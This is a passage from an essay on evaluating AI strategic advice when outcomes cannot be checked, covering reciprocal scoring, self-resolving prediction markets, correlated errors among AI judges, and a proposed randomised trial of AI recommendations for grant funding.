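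Their first experiment used ten questions about the following month, such as the number of COVID-19 cases and the price of oil, so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of top forecasters, and a control group by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups were almost equal at −0.53 and −0.52, and the control group was worse at −0.34. The group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better on a secondary measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

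This is good evidence that people work as hard to match experts as to match reality. However, the expert panel was itself competing for accuracy prizes on the same questions. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a question that never resolves, where neither the panel nor the people trying to match it would have that incentive.

The second experiment came closer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 under each of 13 policies. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their pooled forecast of deaths without any new policy was 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

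The ranking of the policies could still be right even though the totals were wrong. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters were considering a stricter order than most American states had tried. Both teams had read the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement is weak evidence that those sources were right. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15 percent.

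In the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Without that instruction, forecasters who expect the government to require masks only when many people are dying may predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if they think masks work. The same problem can arise when asking whether thieves will steal an AI company's model if it delays training, because a company may delay when it already feels threatened.

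In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which measures would most reduce catastrophic risks. AI companies and their funders face similar questions.

### Markets that settle on their own final forecast

An ordinary prediction market pays traders according to what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never needs to know. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one:

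score = r × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Here *p* is the forecast before a participant changes it, *q* is the forecast after the change, and *r* is the final forecast. A participant who raises the forecast from 50 to 60 percent earns about 0.06 if the market closes at 70 percent and loses about 0.06 if it closes at 40 percent.

People who are paid to agree with a later forecaster may try to mislead that forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that lying stops being profitable once enough other people, each with independent evidence, have forecast between the liar and the later forecaster. Participants too near the end for this to work get the flat fee. If everyone repeats the same number, they earn nothing because nobody has improved on the previous forecast.

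The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given the truth. The economists wrote that the most important next step was to test the design on real people, and noted that experiments on related methods had given mixed results.

Others have tested a cruder version that pays out on the closing price. The usual worry is that traders will ignore the facts and bet on what they think others will bet, as in the beauty contest to which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, reply that traders need something obvious to coordinate on, and the only thing they all share is the question itself, so they should take it at face value and bet on the facts. Their experiment had six participants, too few for statistical conclusions,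 but trading looked similar whether the market paid out on the closing price or on the actual outcome. In a follow-up, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that the two kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, gives a sceptical account of self-resolving markets, comparing them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was correct for 75 percent of them. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so the market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work.

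Traders are probably more likely to take a question at face value if it has a factual answer that many people know something about, because the facts are then an obvious thing to coordinate on. If the question is which of two research agendas is better, a famous scientist's opinion might be a more obvious choice.

### When the judges share an error

All three methods work better when the judges know different things, and AI models may not. Companies train them on much of the same text, and often use one model's output to train another. If their errors are correlated, adding more of them helps very little. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges who would be as accurate on average is:

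n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 models and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 2.

Suppose 20 models estimate the chance that a fashionable line of research will succeed. Nineteen share the field's optimism and estimate 60 percent, while one gives the true figure, 10 percent. Under reciprocal scoring, the accurate model gets the worst score. In a self-resolving market, it would lose about 0.75 for moving the forecast from 60 to 10 percent if the other models then moved it back. Truth serum can reward minority answers. If 5 percent of models gave an answer, and the models had predicted on average that 2 percent would give it, that answer would score log 2.5, or about 0.92. But a wrong answer with the same percentages would score just as high.

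In the extreme case, two copies of the same model could each predict the other's answer almost perfectly without looking at the evidence, and both would get excellent reciprocal scores. Using models from several companies should help, though nobody can tell how much from the scores alone.

A funder could estimate the correlation by checking how often the models make the same mistakes on questions that do resolve. It could also hide some of those questions among the unresolvable ones and score the answers against the actual outcomes. A model that had learned to give the conventional answer would lose points whenever that answer was wrong. This works only if the models can't tell which questions will resolve, but a question about next year's experiment looks quite different from one about whether an agenda was worth ten years of effort.

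### Early predictions with clear answers

Strategic advice usually rests on some claims that can eventually be checked. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a $1 million project because it has a 40 percent chance of technical success, would bring $50 million in benefits if it succeeded, and nobody else would do it. The expected benefit is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million. Within a few years, the funder can score the 40 percent forecast against the technical result, just as it can score a programme manager's forecasts about milestones.

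The adviser may never learn much about the other two estimates. Suppose success was worth $5 million and another laboratory had a 50 percent chance of doing the same work anyway. The expected benefit was then 0.4 × $5 million × 0.5, or $1 million. In that case, the adviser forecast the technical result perfectly but overestimated the project's value by a factor of 20, and better forecasts of technical success would hardly improve its choices.

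Karger and colleagues describe a "rigor-relevance gap" in forecasting tournaments, whose questions are easy to score but often of little use to decision-makers. Funders can narrow this gap, for instance by tracking how often the applicants they reject find funding for their work elsewhere.

An adviser that forecasts technical results well may also be better at judging importance, since both depend on understanding the field. Researchers could test part of this by asking models for forecasts that resolve after six months and others that resolve after five years, then checking whether the same models do best on both. The link could weaken if developers began training models specifically to predict early results.

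### A randomised trial of AI advice

A funder could instead test the choices themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues note that markets used to choose between actions need some randomness, because traders can't be rewarded for forecasts about an option nobody takes. A trial of AI advice would need randomness for a similar reason.

Suppose a funder has 500 proposals and money for 100. An AI adviser and a panel of experts rank them separately, and 60 proposals appear in both top hundreds. The funder supports those 60, which leaves 40 that only the adviser chose and 40 that only the panel chose. It randomly pairs each of the adviser's 40 with one of the panel's and tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fund, so about 20 grants go to each side's picks. It then tracks all 80 proposals, funded or not, and has experts rate the results without knowing who chose each proposal.

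Tracking the projects that lose a grant lottery matters because the best projects may gain little from the money. Suppose the adviser's typical choice produces 10 units of value with a grant and 8 without, while the panel's produces 7 and 2. If only one project in each pair can be funded, funding the adviser's choice yields 12 units in total (10 + 2) and funding the panel's yields 15 (7 + 8), even though the adviser's funded projects produce more than the panel's.

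The size of the trial depends on how small a difference the funder wants to detect. With the usual error rates, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the pairs' totals would take about 126 pairs, or just over three annual rounds. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 785 pairs, or 20 years. Detecting a hit rate of 2 percent against 1 percent would take at least 4,600 pairs and 115 years. An agency that made 2,000 grants a year, with the same rate of disagreement, would have 800 pairs in each round. It could choose the grants for the 785-pair trial in 2027 and, if they lasted three years, have ratings of the finished work by about 2031. It would reach 4,600 pairs in six rounds, but would then have to wait much longer to see which grants were hits.

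The trial would test advice only on proposals that people submitted and that the adviser or the panel recommended. If both overlooked a brilliant idea, nobody would find out unless the funder also funded a few proposals that both had rejected. Applicants could also distort the results by asking the same AI model to rewrite their proposals until it recommended them.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

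By 2031 the funder would no longer be using its 2027 model. In Metaculus's comparisons, the bots' deficit fell from 20 points to just over 1 between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, a shorter time than most grants last. A careful verdict on one model could therefore describe a model that nobody would still consult.

The 2027 model's win over the panel doesn't show that its successors would also win, because newer models have not always done better. The bots' deficit grew from 9 points in late 2024 to 20 by the second quarter of 2025, although different questions may explain some of that. A developer can also make a model better at most things but worse at one, such as telling a user that a favourite project is a bad idea.

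The funder could instead treat the trial as a test of a procedure, such as giving the best available model the full proposals and a fixed set of instructions. People already judge foundations and expert panels this way, although their members change. The results would then form the procedure's track record, but each new model would give the funder another reason to question whether that record still applied.

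The trial's data could also be used to judge new models. For each pair, the funder could ask the 2031 model which proposal it preferred. In about half of the pairs, the coin will have chosen the same proposal by chance. If those pairs produced more value than the others, the new model's preferences were better than chance, and the funder would know this within a day instead of after four years. The same test wouldn't work for a new panel, because its members would remember how the field had developed. The newest model will often have learned this too, unless its training data ended before the results began to appear.

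### Whether AI advice can earn a useful record

The case for scoring AI advice is that it could be tested the way drugs are. A doctor never learns whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, but a trial can still show whether the drug works by comparing many patients who took it with many who didn't. If 100 foundations used the same model and each had 40 disagreements a year, they would collect 4,000 pairs annually, almost enough to detect a doubling of the hit rate from one year's grants. No human adviser could read that many proposals. A funder can also rerun the model with the applicant's name removed, or with an argument reversed, to see whether its ranking depends on the wrong things. Even a modest track record would improve on what funders rely on now, since expert reviewers often barely agree with one another and hardly any of them have a track record at all.

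The case against is that the record would cover the wrong decisions. People most want advice on choices such as whether to delay a model or abandon a research agenda, and there aren't 4,000 of those to randomise. A good record on grants is relevant only if the same skill carries over, and for the largest choices no result will show whether it did. The grants would mostly be scored by expert ratings and citations, which also shaped the text the models learned from. A model would then tend to make the same mistakes as the measures used to judge it, so its record would look best where it was most misleading. Success would make this worse, because once a model had beaten the panels, funders would have little reason to keep randomising. If 100 foundations then followed the same model, they would all neglect the same ideas at once, as happened with rivals to the beta-amyloid hypothesis, and nobody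 would fund the work that could prove the model wrong.

Funders could deal with the last problem by continuing to settle a tenth of disagreements by chance for as long as they use the adviser. They would find it harder to establish whether skill carries over to larger decisions, but they could test this in steps. They could check whether the models that choose small grants well also choose large grants well, and then whether those models do well on whole programmes, of which a big agency might start a few dozen in a decade. If the same models consistently did best as the decisions grew, funders would have some reason to trust them with a decision one size larger. Trusting them with a choice as unusual as Anthropic's delay would still require extrapolation.
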